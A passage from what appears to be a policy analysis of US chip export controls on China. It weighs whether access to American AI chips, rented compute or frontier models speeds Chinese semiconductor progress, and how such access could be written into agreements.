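Feith replies that China came to lead in solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without any comparable American controls, so it does not need export controls to motivate it to build an industry. China has also had ambitions in chips for decades. Hua Hong was founded in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000, and in 2014 the government announced a plan to lead every major part of the industry by 2030.

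The market share is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a country buys 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones, and foreign sales then fall to 14, the domestic share rises from 10 to about 42 per cent even though the country makes no more chips. China's output has grown, but part of the change in share reflects Nvidia's lost sales.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of control as one. Refusing to sell finished AI chips gives Huawei customers, revenue and programmers who have to learn its software, while refusing to sell chipmaking machines limits how many chips Huawei can get made. While wafers and memory are scarce, extra customers raise Huawei's prices more than its output, so the chip ban backfires slowly if at all. American leverage would suffer more if the machine controls failed. SMIC is already testing a Chinese-made lithography machine of an older type, DUV,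 and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV prototype, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

Help from frontier models would add more to the first effect than to the second. Engineers with more customers and better tools could write better kernels within months, but they would still have to wait for the machines.

### Does access keep a country dependent?

A third group favours continued sales, so that Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software and have less reason to pay for domestic ones. The best evidence for this view is that Nvidia had nearly the whole Chinese market when developers there could buy its chips freely. According to AI Frontiers, even in 2024 China legally imported around a million of the weaker chips that Nvidia made for it, many more than Huawei could produce.

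But this works only if the buyer keeps buying, and Beijing evidently prefers a shortage to continued dependence. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Eye on China reports that in April 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia had sold none because "The Chinese central government has not let them buy the chips". Parekh adds that Nvidia stopped all sales to China in November.

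Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent indefinitely was not realistic. Rasser argued that controls give the United States time to extend its lead, but conceded that a technologically independent China would be more likely to take others by surprise, so dependence has some value while it lasts. According to Asia Society, another drawback of selling Nvidia chips to China is that Huawei could export more of its own if Chinese laboratories could fill their data centres with Nvidia's.

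Access to models would probably create less dependence than access to chips. A laboratory that leaves Nvidia has to replace years of software written for CUDA. An engineer who loses one model can give the same RTL, tests and notes to another and carry on, perhaps more slowly. The argument that access creates dependence is strongest for the suppliers of Chinese design agents, which would lose customers to American models. But those suppliers could still build on open-weight models, and Beijing could discourage the use of American models as it discouraged the H200.

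### What a recipient keeps when access ends

A state that negotiates over AI access needs to know how much of the benefit it can take back. Suppose models shorten the doubling time of a recipient's chip output from 12 months to 10, and the supplier closes the accounts after two years. By then the recipient makes 32 per cent more chips than it would have made without the models. Closing the accounts stops this lead from growing, but if output then grows at the old rate, the recipient stays 32 per cent ahead, which is a lead of nearly five months.

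Some of what the recipient has gained loses value over time. Kernels need rewriting for a chip with a new architecture, and recipes need adjusting as machines age. A finished accelerator design remains useful until a better one replaces it. Design software may last longest, because engineers can keep improving it and use it for every later chip. The recipient also keeps the agent's notes, scripts and test programs, which an open-weight model can use.

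Rented compute is easier to withdraw. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that already provide a significant amount of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days to get a licence, Morrison Foerster explains. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100 chips. But withdrawing compute does not take back what a company has already made with it. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, Parekh reports, but it still has Kimi K3, which it trained partly on chips rented abroad.

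A notice period also has a drawback for the supplier, because it gives customers time to prepare. Chinese firms stockpiled memory before the American controls of 2024 took effect, and a design team with 90 days' notice of losing a model can rush its hardest problems through first. The threat of withdrawal is strongest in the middle of a project, when the chip is only half verified and of no use, and weakest just after tape-out.

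### Writing access into an agreement

Limits on quantity work better for chips than for models. The American conditions for licensed chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) cap shipments of a product at 50 per cent of the volume sold for use in the United States and forbid diverting factory capacity from American customers. Such a cap works because each chip does a limited amount of computing. But a few thousand dollars' worth of model use can improve a design tool or a kernel that is used with every chip a country makes, so limiting tokens would give little protection.

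An agreement could instead control where the chips are made. A supplier could help an Indian or Gulf firm design an accelerator on condition that it is made in a member country. The recipient would get a chip suited to its needs, and the supplier would keep control over production. These countries may value approved-designer status and reserved production capacity at TSMC more than a better model, and both are much easier to suspend.

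The same condition would mean little to China, which has its own factories and wants to stop depending on foreign ones. The safest form of access for China would exclude chip work, especially work on yield and memory. A provider could not enforce this exclusion well because much accelerator work looks like other engineering. Negotiators should therefore assume that general access will include some help with chips, and ask for enough in return to make up for it.

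If China opened its data centres to inspectors in return for access to frontier models, it could close them again within a day, but the United States could not take back the chip designs China had obtained. The supplier could release access in stages, each after the recipient had taken a step that is equally hard to undo, such as shipping chips out of the country or dismantling a facility. It would also do better to secure its main concessions early, because its offer of chips loses value as the recipient makes more of its own.

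The recipient also has reason for caution. Feith recounts that Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and approved the more powerful H200 in December. In November 2026 it imposed new licence requirements on countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. A state that has seen these reversals will keep building its own chips even if it accepts an offer of access, and may use the access to build them sooner. A long-term commitment would weaken its motive to do so, but the provider would give up some of the power to withdraw access that made the offer attractive to it.
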